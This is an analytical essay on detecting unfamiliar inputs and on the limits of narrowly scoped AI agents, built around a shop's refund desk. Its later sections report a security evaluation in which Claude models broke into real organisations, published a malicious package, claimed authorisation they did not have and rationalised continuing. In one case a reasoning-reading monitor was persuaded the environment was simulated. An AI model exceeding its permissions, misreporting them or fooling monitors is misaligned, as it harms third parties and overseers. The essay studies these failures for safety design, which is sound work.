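Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. Over 100,000 claims, slightly less than a year's work for the shop, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar claims | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar claims | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

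About 98% of the alarms are false, even though the detector isn't especially bad. Familiar claims are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the unfamiliar ones. An employee would get about 15 alarms a day and find an unfamiliar claim roughly twice a week.

Five unfamiliar claims get through. If the desk also gets 1% of familiar claims wrong, about 950 ordinary errors get through too, so five more would hardly matter unless they were much worse. They can't be much worse at the refund desk, because it can't pay more than the price of the order. In a system without such caps, one of the five could do more damage than all 950 ordinary errors together. A detector therefore matters most where the gate's fixed limits are weakest.

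Moving the threshold only exchanges false alarms for misses. To get fewer of both, the designers need a better score.

### Why no detector works everywhere

Fang and colleagues proved that no learning method can produce a good detector for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources. The simplest reason is that the two sources may overlap, so some inputs could come from either.

Suppose a tenth of ordinary claims and half the claims from a new kind of fraud include a blurred photograph. If the fraud accounts for 1 claim in 1,000, a blurred photograph almost certainly comes from an honest customer, and the detector should let it pass. If the fraud accounts for half of all claims, a blurred photograph is five times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest customer, and the detector should flag it. The test claims contain no fraud, so they can't be used to estimate how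 common it is or how often its photographs are blurred.

The proof uses the same idea in general form. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, a particular detector's expected error is

R(α) = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out

where R_in and R_out are its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Plotted against α, this is a straight line. The lowest achievable error is a bent line when the sources overlap, because different detectors are best at different values of α. A detector trained only on familiar examples has one straight line and can't follow the bend.

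Removing the overlap doesn't always help. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this part of the result. Any finite set of familiar examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of sources, and an unfamiliar input could lie in any gap between the examples.

They also found conditions under which detection can work. Suppose the designers know that every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some distance τ. Then any input within τ of a familiar example must also be familiar, and the detector can flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it gets more examples. The designers may not know in advance how many examples they need, unless they also know a limit on how varied the familiar inputs are. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical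 detectors may do well on popular benchmarks because those benchmarks have such gaps between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

At the refund desk, a claim in Finnish may be far from every English test claim, so a detector has a good chance of flagging it. But a fraudster who copies the wording of honest claims leaves no gap between those claims and the false one for a detector to find. Fang and colleagues advise designing different detectors for different settings instead of looking for one that works everywhere, and they repeat it in a longer version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

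### The wrong questions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out a more specific problem with the methods in common use. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. Its training doesn't require it to learn what separates either of them from an aeroplane, so it may classify an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence.

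One family of methods measures how far an input's features, the network's internal description of it, are from those of the training examples. Researchers trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A feature-based detector scored a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

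Another family of methods treats uncertainty about the label as a sign that a picture is unfamiliar. These methods can flag a familiar picture that is hard to label because it contains several objects, and they can miss an unfamiliar picture that gets a confident label. At the refund desk, they would flag a blurred photograph of a kettle, but a sharp photograph of a cracked phone would be classified as damage even though the shop has never sold phones.

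Li and colleagues tested such methods on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images. On average, the detectors missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. In the refund example, that would let through 60 unfamiliar claims a year instead of five. Detection was even worse for a language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where more than 90% of the inputs from two other datasets passed as familiar.

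The obvious fixes had limited success. The researchers added an "anything else" category to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, and trained it with pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Training a network to be unsure about outliers improved detection on most tests but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures. This would be a bad trade-off for a shop whose customers keep buying new phones, since different cameras take different pictures of the same things. Detection improved slowly with larger models and more data, but even the largest model made errors that no method based on its features could remove.

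Flagging inputs that are improbable under the familiar distribution seems more principled, but every long complaint, even an ordinary one, is extremely improbable word for word. The detector needs to compare that probability with the probability of the same complaint coming from an unfamiliar source, and nobody has a model of all unfamiliar sources.

These results are mostly about image classifiers, and they don't rule out a useful detector for a particular job. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra category can work when the designers know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. For example, the owner could collect claims about gift cards before the shop sells any, but that wouldn't cover the cases nobody expected.

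### The door and the new machine

A detector can also miss a change because nothing about it looks strange. The LessWrong discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* gives two examples. In one, a factory robot controlled by an AI system drops a part, tries to retrieve it, and opens the emergency exit. Its camera then shows bright daylight, open sky and buildings.

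One participant proposed detecting unfamiliar situations with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data. An autoencoder trained on factory scenes would reconstruct a view from outside the factory with a large error. If the error exceeded a threshold, a simpler controller would stop the robot.

Another participant replied with a case in which the factory installs a new machine that has some AI of its own. The robot never trained with other AI systems, so this difference may matter a great deal. But the machine is still a metal box on a factory floor, so the autoencoder may compress it well. The robot would then carry on, possibly doing something that was right with the old machines but is wrong with this one.

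The proponent then suggested having the robot predict what its sensors will show next and stopping it when its prediction errors accumulate. This is an improvement because the errors will reveal a new machine that looks ordinary but moves in ways the robot doesn't expect. It wouldn't help if the machine behaved predictably but the right way to treat it had changed. At the refund desk, for example, if a manufacturer announced that a kettle was dangerous and that customers must not send it back, the next claim for that kettle would still look exactly like the last one.

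The same discussion began with a more hopeful idea, which a participant derived from a remark by Christiano. A system in a situation so unlike its training that it no longer pursues the intended goal might also be too confused to act intelligently, so its failure would be harmless.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun counts against this. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level and succeeded about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, but it no longer pursued its apparent goal. It ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall.

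Plaut's group then tried to have the agent notice the change and hand control to an expert. Several established detectors did no better than calling the expert at random, probably because a moved coin is only a small yellow difference in a familiar scene. The best methods were simple. One called for help when the agent was unsure of its next move. Another called with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer a level took, the more likely the agent was to have received help. This method worked because running to the wrong wall in CoinRun does no harm, so help could arrive late.

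### What is unfamiliar to a model that has read the internet?

A classifier trained on a million labelled pictures has a well-defined training distribution. A language model's is harder to define, because the model first learns from a large part of the public internet and then trains further on instructions, conversations and tasks. Companies rarely publish either set of data. Plaut notes that a situation that is new relative to the later training may have been common in the earlier text.

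A refund claim in Portuguese may closely resemble the model's training data, which includes a great deal of Portuguese and probably many complaints about kettles. But the claim is still unfamiliar to the shop, which has never measured how well the desk handles Portuguese. This lack of measurement matters more for safety, because the measured error rate comes from the shop's tests and not from the model's training.

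In practice, the owner can treat a claim as familiar if it resembles the claims the refund desk was tested on. A separate program can compare each new claim with the test records, without access to the model's training data. Further training on the shop's own claims might also help. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) summarises an experiment on the LLaMA models which found that training on familiar data can improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Comparison with the test set works for a refund desk because its claims resemble each other. An assistant that handles whatever its user brings up has no comparable test set, and a detector strict enough to be reassuring would stop it several times an hour.

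Many researchers therefore measure a language model's uncertainty instead. Plaut and colleagues compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Chat models were more often right when they gave their top answer a higher probability, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. However, answers given a probability of 90% weren't necessarily right 90% of the time. The shop could use these probabilities to decide which claims an employee should see, provided it set the threshold from its own results.

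Methods from image recognition may be useful here. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat a language model's choice of each next word as a classification and adapt existing detectors to it. They report that this finds false statements in reasoning tasks with strong accuracy, and that it needs no extra training and only one answer from the model.

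### Agents that notice too late

An agent takes many steps, and a warning is most useful before a harmful step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most existing methods for quantifying uncertainty are designed for single answers, and that researchers have not settled how to evaluate these methods in agents.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how early in a run an agent's failure can be predicted. Agents running on five openly available models answered difficult research questions by searching the web, with up to 80 tool calls per question, and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of the run, a successful run showed higher confidence than a failed one about 85% of the time. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the other measures ranked the successful run higher more than 60% of the time, and nine-tenths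 of the way through, all of them were still below 70%. Combining several measures didn't help.

This appears to be because agents keep changing direction. In one of the three sets of questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 switches. An agent's low confidence halfway through a run often refers to an approach it is about to abandon. The researchers recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low.

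That is sensible for web research, where a failed run wastes only time and money. It is much less useful for an agent that pays people or deletes files along the way. Bounded tasks may have an advantage, because a session that makes one decision and then submits a proposal to the gate has no long series of intermediate steps, and its confidence is available before anything takes effect. But nobody seems to have tested whether the final-step result holds for such short sessions.

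*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) also found that stated confidence and word probabilities predict failure poorly on long tasks. Repeated actions may be another warning sign, because the steps the paper identified as the points of failure were highly repetitive and made little progress. An ordinary program outside the model could count these repetitions, even if it couldn't tell why the agent was stuck.

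Agents also have trouble recognising when they shouldn't act at all. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or query the other, for example because a tool has failed or two records conflict. An agent that always acts gets no pairs right, and one that guesses whether to act gets at most about a quarter right. Of 17 models, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 got fewer than half. Models that were better at tasks in general weren't reliably better at this.

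Some agents took the irreversible step first. An agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one would cancel the flight, discover that no suitable seat existed, and report the problem to a customer who now had no flight. In its final message, the agent correctly declined to continue. A gate could prevent this particular mistake by blocking any cancellation until the new seat is on hold, without any judgement about whether the situation is unfamiliar.

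Simple instructions may help too. Plaut describes an experiment in which 12 models used tools to work on 144 simulated tasks. When the prompt listed situations in which the agent had to quit, such as when it couldn't rule out harm, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Another language model scored the results, and the experiment didn't show whether the improvement came from the option to quit or just from the reminder to be careful. Even so, the change takes so little effort that a shop might as well make it.

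### A guarantee for agents that ask

Once the detector flags a situation, someone has to decide what to do. Plaut argues that agents should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help, so that one person can supervise many of them. He and his colleagues have proved that, under certain assumptions, asking for help in this way lets an agent learn a job without disaster.

Ordinary learning by trial and error can't offer such a guarantee. Suppose one of two unmarked doors leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. An agent that has to try a door to learn what is behind it can't go back if it picks the wrong one. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent can instead ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do.

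The agent also needs some way to use the mentor's advice more than once. The proof assumes that advice transfers between similar situations. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s and r is the reward, then

|r(s, m(s)) − r(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Using the mentor's action from another situation s′ changes the reward by at most L times the distance between the two situations. A similar condition limits how much using that action changes what happens next.

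A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, such as paying a claim for a cracked kettle. The agent then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is similar enough, for example a claim for a cracked teapot, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and remembers the answer.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as the agent runs longer, its average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions where it asks for help approaches zero. This holds even when mistakes are irreversible and the agent never encounters exactly the same situation twice. The agent does only as well as its mentor, so a mentor who approves fraudulent claims will teach it to approve them too.

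How fast the requests decline depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of requests over T decisions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, which could change the figures considerably, this gives the following shares for a million decisions:

| Dimensions | Share of decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
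| 100 | 93% |

A photograph and a customer's message take far more than ten dimensions to describe. The researchers call their bounds "only barely sublinear" in such cases and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. Starting the agent with a set of past decisions, which the refund shop has, could greatly reduce the number of requests.

The proof also assumes that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations. The work on image classifiers suggests nobody has one. The proof further assumes that a mentor is always available and that the agent can observe everything relevant. The theorem is best read as showing that asking for help is a sound strategy if the agent can already detect unfamiliar situations.

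A badly trained agent might also avoid asking. Plaut concedes that a system with unwanted aims would misreport its uncertainty, and he intends his approach as part of training, not to catch such a system later. In the bounded design, the detector sits outside the model and doesn't depend on the model's reports. This is safer, but a separate program may miss signs of uncertainty that appear only inside the model.

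In later work with Liaw, Plaut removed the mentor and let the agent decline to act when a situation was too unfamiliar. The agent at first acts only in situations very close to its training, then slowly extends that range. This approach also has a proof, but the proof assumes that declining is always safe.

### When the safe action isn't safe

A fallback needs as much testing as the main system, including in the unusual situations that trigger it, because stopping isn't always safe. An employee can leave a refund claim until Monday, but a car can't stop safely in the fast lane of a motorway. Even at the shop, stopping can do harm if a session has cancelled a customer's order and not yet placed the replacement.

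Self-driving taxis are the best-measured example. Each system only drives one car. Its developer writes down an operating domain, including the permitted streets, speeds and weather. Ordinary software can check much of this without a detector, for example by comparing the car's position with a map. The refund shop could do the same with a list of the products and languages it has tested. But such a list includes only conditions that somebody thought to write down. Plaut cites a crash that the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on in 2019. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because its software couldn't identify someone crossing the street outside a crosswalk.

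Within their domain, Waymo's driverless cars have a much better safety record than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that the cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and about 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. The 85% figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. Waymo's own researchers wrote the study, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and took the human crash rates from public records.

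These numbers are strong evidence that a narrow agent can do a difficult job in public more safely than people do. They reflect the whole arrangement, including the written domain, the fallbacks and the remote staff who can advise a car. But they count only crashes, so they leave out cars that stop in a junction until help arrives.

A fallback contributed to the worst injury in the history of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering analysis by Exponent, commissioned by Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is usually a good idea after a side impact, but here the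 car should have stayed where it was.

The software had put an extraordinary situation into an ordinary category, as the factory robot might do with the new machine. A stricter threshold for flagging unfamiliar situations might not have helped, since the system acted on a definite but wrong classification. A simple rule against moving after contact with a person would have helped, but only if the car had recognised that a person was still underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

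Requests for help can fail too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

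Unfamiliar inputs often have a common cause and arrive together, but the earlier calculation of false alarms assumed a steady rate. If a courier's lorry overturned, the refund shop might receive 300 unusual claims in one day, which would take an employee 25 hours at five minutes each. A shop that plans for the average number of requests will be short of staff on the days when help matters most. The shop could let the claims wait, but delay was a bigger problem for Waymo's cars because they were waiting in the middle of the street.

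Afterwards, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A car at one dark signal can't tell whether a single light has failed or half the city has lost power.

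## What goes wrong when an agent sees only its own task?

Suppose the maker of the shop's $60 kettle announces a safety recall because a crack near the base can expose a live wire. The next morning, a customer sends a photograph of a cracked kettle that arrived 12 days ago. One session finds the damage, another applies the refund rule, and the gate lets the payment through. A third session writes the shop's usual reply, which says the money is on its way and the customer doesn't need to return the kettle. The kettle still boils water, so the customer keeps using it.

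That afternoon, another customer complains that the same model of kettle gave them a slight shock. Theirs arrived 41 days ago, so the desk declines the claim, as the written rule requires.

Both replies should have told the customer to unplug the kettle. But the recall notice was in the owner's mailbox, where the sessions that handled the claims couldn't read it. An open-ended agent with access to the whole mailbox might have found it.

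Critics of bounded tasks turn cases like this into a general argument:

1. Whether an action is right can depend on context, meaning facts outside the task description.
2. A narrow agent lacks those facts by design.
3. So it will sometimes act wrongly while meeting its goal and passing the gate.

Designers can give an agent any fact they expect to be relevant, but it will lack the context that nobody thought to include. The shop's sessions, for example, receive the delivery date and the price, but nothing that the designers failed to anticipate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists this "limited perspective" among the structural causes of failure when several agents work together.

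The conclusion also assumes that the gate lacks the same facts as the agent. A gate with a current list of recalled products could have stopped both replies. "Sometimes" also doesn't specify how often the agent goes wrong or how badly. If 1% of the shop's 300 daily claims involve this kettle, and the owner takes five days to read the notice, about 15 customers get a dangerous reply. An employee might make the same mistake on the first day, but would probably hear about the recall from a colleague or a worried customer before the fifth day.

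### What the instructions leave out

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people don't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts that matter. Even a simple contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so the paper calls their misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

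People manage with incomplete contracts because shared norms fill many of the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. She can infer that if she broke it, the employer might charge her, others might not hire her, or she would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

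Adding "never break a vase" to the robot's instructions wouldn't solve this. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so that the vase hardly matters. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all of a community's norms into a system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation and assign those actions a negative value.

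The shop's refund rule is an incomplete contract too. A good clerk would warn a customer about a recalled kettle even though the rule doesn't cover warnings. The clerk needs to know a norm (shops warn people about dangerous goods) and a fact (this kettle is dangerous). The vase robot of 2018 lacked the norm. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about how shops should treat customers, so the model may well be able to state the norm, but that data can't include a recall announced yesterday. A better model can therefore supply missing norms, but the agent also needs a source of information for facts like the recall.

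Contract economics also contains an argument against small tasks. When nobody can specify good decisions in advance, it can be best to give ownership to whoever makes the most important ones, because an owner bears the consequences of, for example, ignoring a recall. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent. For AI, it would mean rewarding a system for wider results as well as for its own task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a program that labels photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, both of which would fall if it labelled people offensively.

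That is a broad goal, the kind the bounded design is meant to avoid. A session with no stake in the shop's future has little reason to protect itself, but also little reason to look for recall notices.

Other results from the same field are more favorable to the bounded design. Contract writers sometimes leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more, which is roughly what the owner does by revising the refund rule each month. But an agent rewarded for passing its test of completion may neglect whatever the test doesn't measure, as teachers may when a school pays them according to test scores. A shop that can measure speed but not helpfulness may therefore do better if it doesn't reward speed very strongly.

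The problem remains when systems take instructions in ordinary language. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each. Requests also leave things unsaid. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a friend who goes to get someone a coffee. The friend won't return with raw beans or a cup taken from a stranger, though nobody ruled these out. An agent might do either, and if asked to get a refund for a bad toaster, it might write a legal threat on fake letterhead.

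Their essay, from July 2026, proposes measuring how far an agent's behaviour departs from what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. One way is to give the agent the same request in several contexts, each with a different reasonable response. This test would be useful for the refund desk, with a claim for an ordinary kettle in one version and for a recalled kettle in another.

Most of their examples involve agents with too much freedom, though. An agent in a refund session has no way to forge a letterhead or rent cloud servers. Missing context leads an open-ended agent to do things that nobody wanted, and the bounded design prevents much of that. But a bounded agent can still take a permitted action in a situation where it is wrong, as in the kettle example.

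### The asthma patients

A good test result may reveal little about what context a model is missing, as a well-known medical case from the 1990s shows. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including one that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death.

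The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients did. But a hospital that sent them home because of the low prediction would have taken away the treatment that made it true. The model had estimated

P(death | asthma, usual treatment)

while the doctors needed

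P(death | asthma, sent home)

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since those patients received the same care. A detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't have helped either, because the records contained plenty of people with asthma. According to a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues on medical models that people can inspect, the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They decided not to use their more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have learned the same pattern and similar ones that nobody could see.

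This was a prediction model, not an agent, and doctors would still have made the decisions. But the refund desk's tests have the same weakness. The owner tested the desk on 2,000 old claims, all from before the recall, and it could have handled every one correctly without any information about recalls.

### When one part has the missing fact

Sometimes an agent lacks a fact that another agent in the system already has. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a case in which one agent handled a phone service and another supervised the job. The phone agent had the required format for usernames but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't request it. The system tried to log in repeatedly until the task failed.

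The example comes from 1,642 records of runs by seven systems in which several agents worked together on programming, mathematics or general assistance. Six experts read about 150 of the records and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection, after a trial in which 94% of its labels matched those of human experts.

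These results could be overstated as evidence against dividing work between agents, because many of the failures had little to do with missing context. Repeating finished steps accounted for 15.7% of failures, not recognising that the task was complete for 12.4%, and ignoring the task's requirements for 11.8%. Losing track of the earlier conversation accounted for only 2.8%. A single agent can also repeat itself or stop too late. The models are also old, mostly versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so newer systems probably fail in different proportions.

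Stricter separation between agents also prevents some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that lost conversation history and repeated steps, as Cemri and colleagues define them, require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. But separation makes other failures possible, including agents colluding to break the rules they work under.

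In June 2025, two companies that build agents drew different lessons from their own experience. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers not to divide work among agents running in parallel. Its example was a copy of the game Flappy Bird, with one agent building the background and another the bird. The first might produce scenery that looks like Super Mario, while the second makes a bird that matches neither that scenery nor the original game. Sending both agents the original request wouldn't be enough, because each makes decisions about style and movement that the other can't see. Cognition recommended using a single agent with the full history of the work, and a separate model to condense that history when it gets too long.

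The same month, Anthropic described its research tool, in which a lead agent sends several others to search for information at once. Early versions gave the searchers short instructions, and some repeated each other's work or misunderstood the question. Anthropic kept the division of work but gave each searcher fuller instructions, with an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits. It reported much better results than with a single agent, although the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

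The companies disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic also wrote that its approach poorly suits jobs where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, including most programming work. Searches can overlap without harm because they only read information, while the pieces of a program have to fit together. This is consistent with the earlier comparisons, in which teams did well on financial analysis and badly on planning.

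So at the refund desk, separate sessions can judge separate claims, but they shouldn't each rewrite part of the refund policy. Cognition's solution, a single agent that holds the complete history, would fix the policy problem but give up much of what makes the design bounded.

### A false statement in the instructions

Agents can also act wrongly because their instructions describe their situation falsely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, the internet was in fact available, and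 the models gained access to three real organisations.

Claude Opus 4.7 extracted data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

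Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models arguably had reasonable grounds to treat what they found as simulated. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also uses the case to illustrate what he calls the context problem. He writes that even a clear rule depends on understanding when it applies. A rule against attacking real organisations doesn't protect an organisation that the agent classifies as part of an exercise.

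Zhu points out that a lack of context can also make safeguards too strict. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack on its systems, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's staff from attackers.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer investigation and revised its view. It wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said about their own beliefs. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems after repeatedly trying to abandon a task that had become impossible.

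The investigators edited the incident records at important moments and reran the models from there to find out what kind of context made a difference. Information about permission did for Opus 4.7.

| Added to the record | How often Opus 4.7 then acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | about 23%, almost all of it only reading |
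| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one.

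Mythos 5 was more worrying. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to mention that it might be real, but did not clearly change its actions. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

One result goes against the critique. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the preceding work. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model in the original run had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. The copies had fewer facts, but they also hadn't spent hours committed to a plan, and they read the evidence better.

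The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no prescribed method or stated scope, so they can't show how agents would have behaved in short sessions behind a gate. A gate that blocked outbound traffic would have prevented all of the incidents, and Anthropic acknowledges that isolation from the internet would have been enough. The runs do show that false context is dangerous, and that correcting it doesn't always correct the agent's behaviour.

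### What more context costs

Giving the agent the missing facts would answer the critique, but only for facts that someone thinks of in advance. For the kettle, an ordinary program could easily check each product against an official list of recalls and add "recalled: yes" or "recalled: no" to the task. This adds almost nothing that the session could misuse. But someone would also have to think of a courier strike, a change in consumer law and a batch of fake reviews, so the owner is again trying to write a complete contract.

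Giving the session the owner's whole mailbox would supply many facts that nobody listed, but also much that has nothing to do with recalls. The mailbox might show that an employee reviews only claims above $200, that the employee is on holiday next week, or that the owner plans to replace the system. A model trying to avoid review could use all of this. The information would make interference easier, which lowers c in the earlier inequality, and some of it would make interference possible in the first place.

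Strangers can also write to the mailbox, so a fraudster could send a false recall notice saying that every buyer of a $900 wardrobe must get an immediate refund without a photograph. The gate would still hold each payment above $200 for an employee, but refunds for a $60 kettle would go out without that check. The shop could let a separate model extract only the product number from each notice and confirm it with the manufacturer, much as CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. But this would again limit the new context to the kinds of facts someone had expected.

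Long inputs can also make a model less reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites earlier research that identified "context pollution", in which distracting material corrupts an agent's reasoning, as a recurring type of failure. Sharing everything between agents can also cause errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that many errors emerged only after agents first saw each other's answers. Agents settled on one answer too early, or dropped a correct answer that only a minority had given.

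A monitor can have this problem too. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A proposed action and a few trustworthy records may give a gate better evidence than the agent's explanation.

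The position of the extra information in the input also matters. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the investigators reminded it which systems were in scope just before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came between the reminder and the decision. This gives short sessions an advantage, because their instructions are always close to the current step.

### Asking, and asking whom

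The owner could have the agent ask when something is unclear, as people do, instead of giving it every fact. An answer about one claim reveals much less than access to a mailbox would. But the agent has to notice that something is missing, and a claim for a recalled kettle looks like any other. In the reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of cases.

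Requiring an agent to ask more questions has limits too. Schneier and Raghavan warn that an agent could score perfectly on their proposed measure by stalling or asking its user too many questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might be a sign that its aims match its user's, but they note that a badly aligned system could ask only about matters where it expects agreement.

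A more practical approach would be for the gate to require the agent to name the person or rule that authorised an unusual action, and then check that source itself before allowing the action. Opus 4.7 readily claimed to have permission but couldn't name who had granted it. This check would also help with an assistant that Zhu describes, which cancelled a stranger's gym reservation to move its user up a waiting list, because the user could authorise changes only to their own bookings.

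The agent also needs a way to stop. When the investigators gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. When they gave it the command later, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

### Who holds the wider view?

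The orchestrator could hold the context instead, while the sessions stay narrow. It would receive the recall notice, pause every claim about that kettle and change the standard reply. This keeps the information away from the model that reads customers' messages. Cemri and colleagues tested a small change of this kind in ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. They report that the task success rate rose by 9.4% when they gave the chief executive agent the final say.

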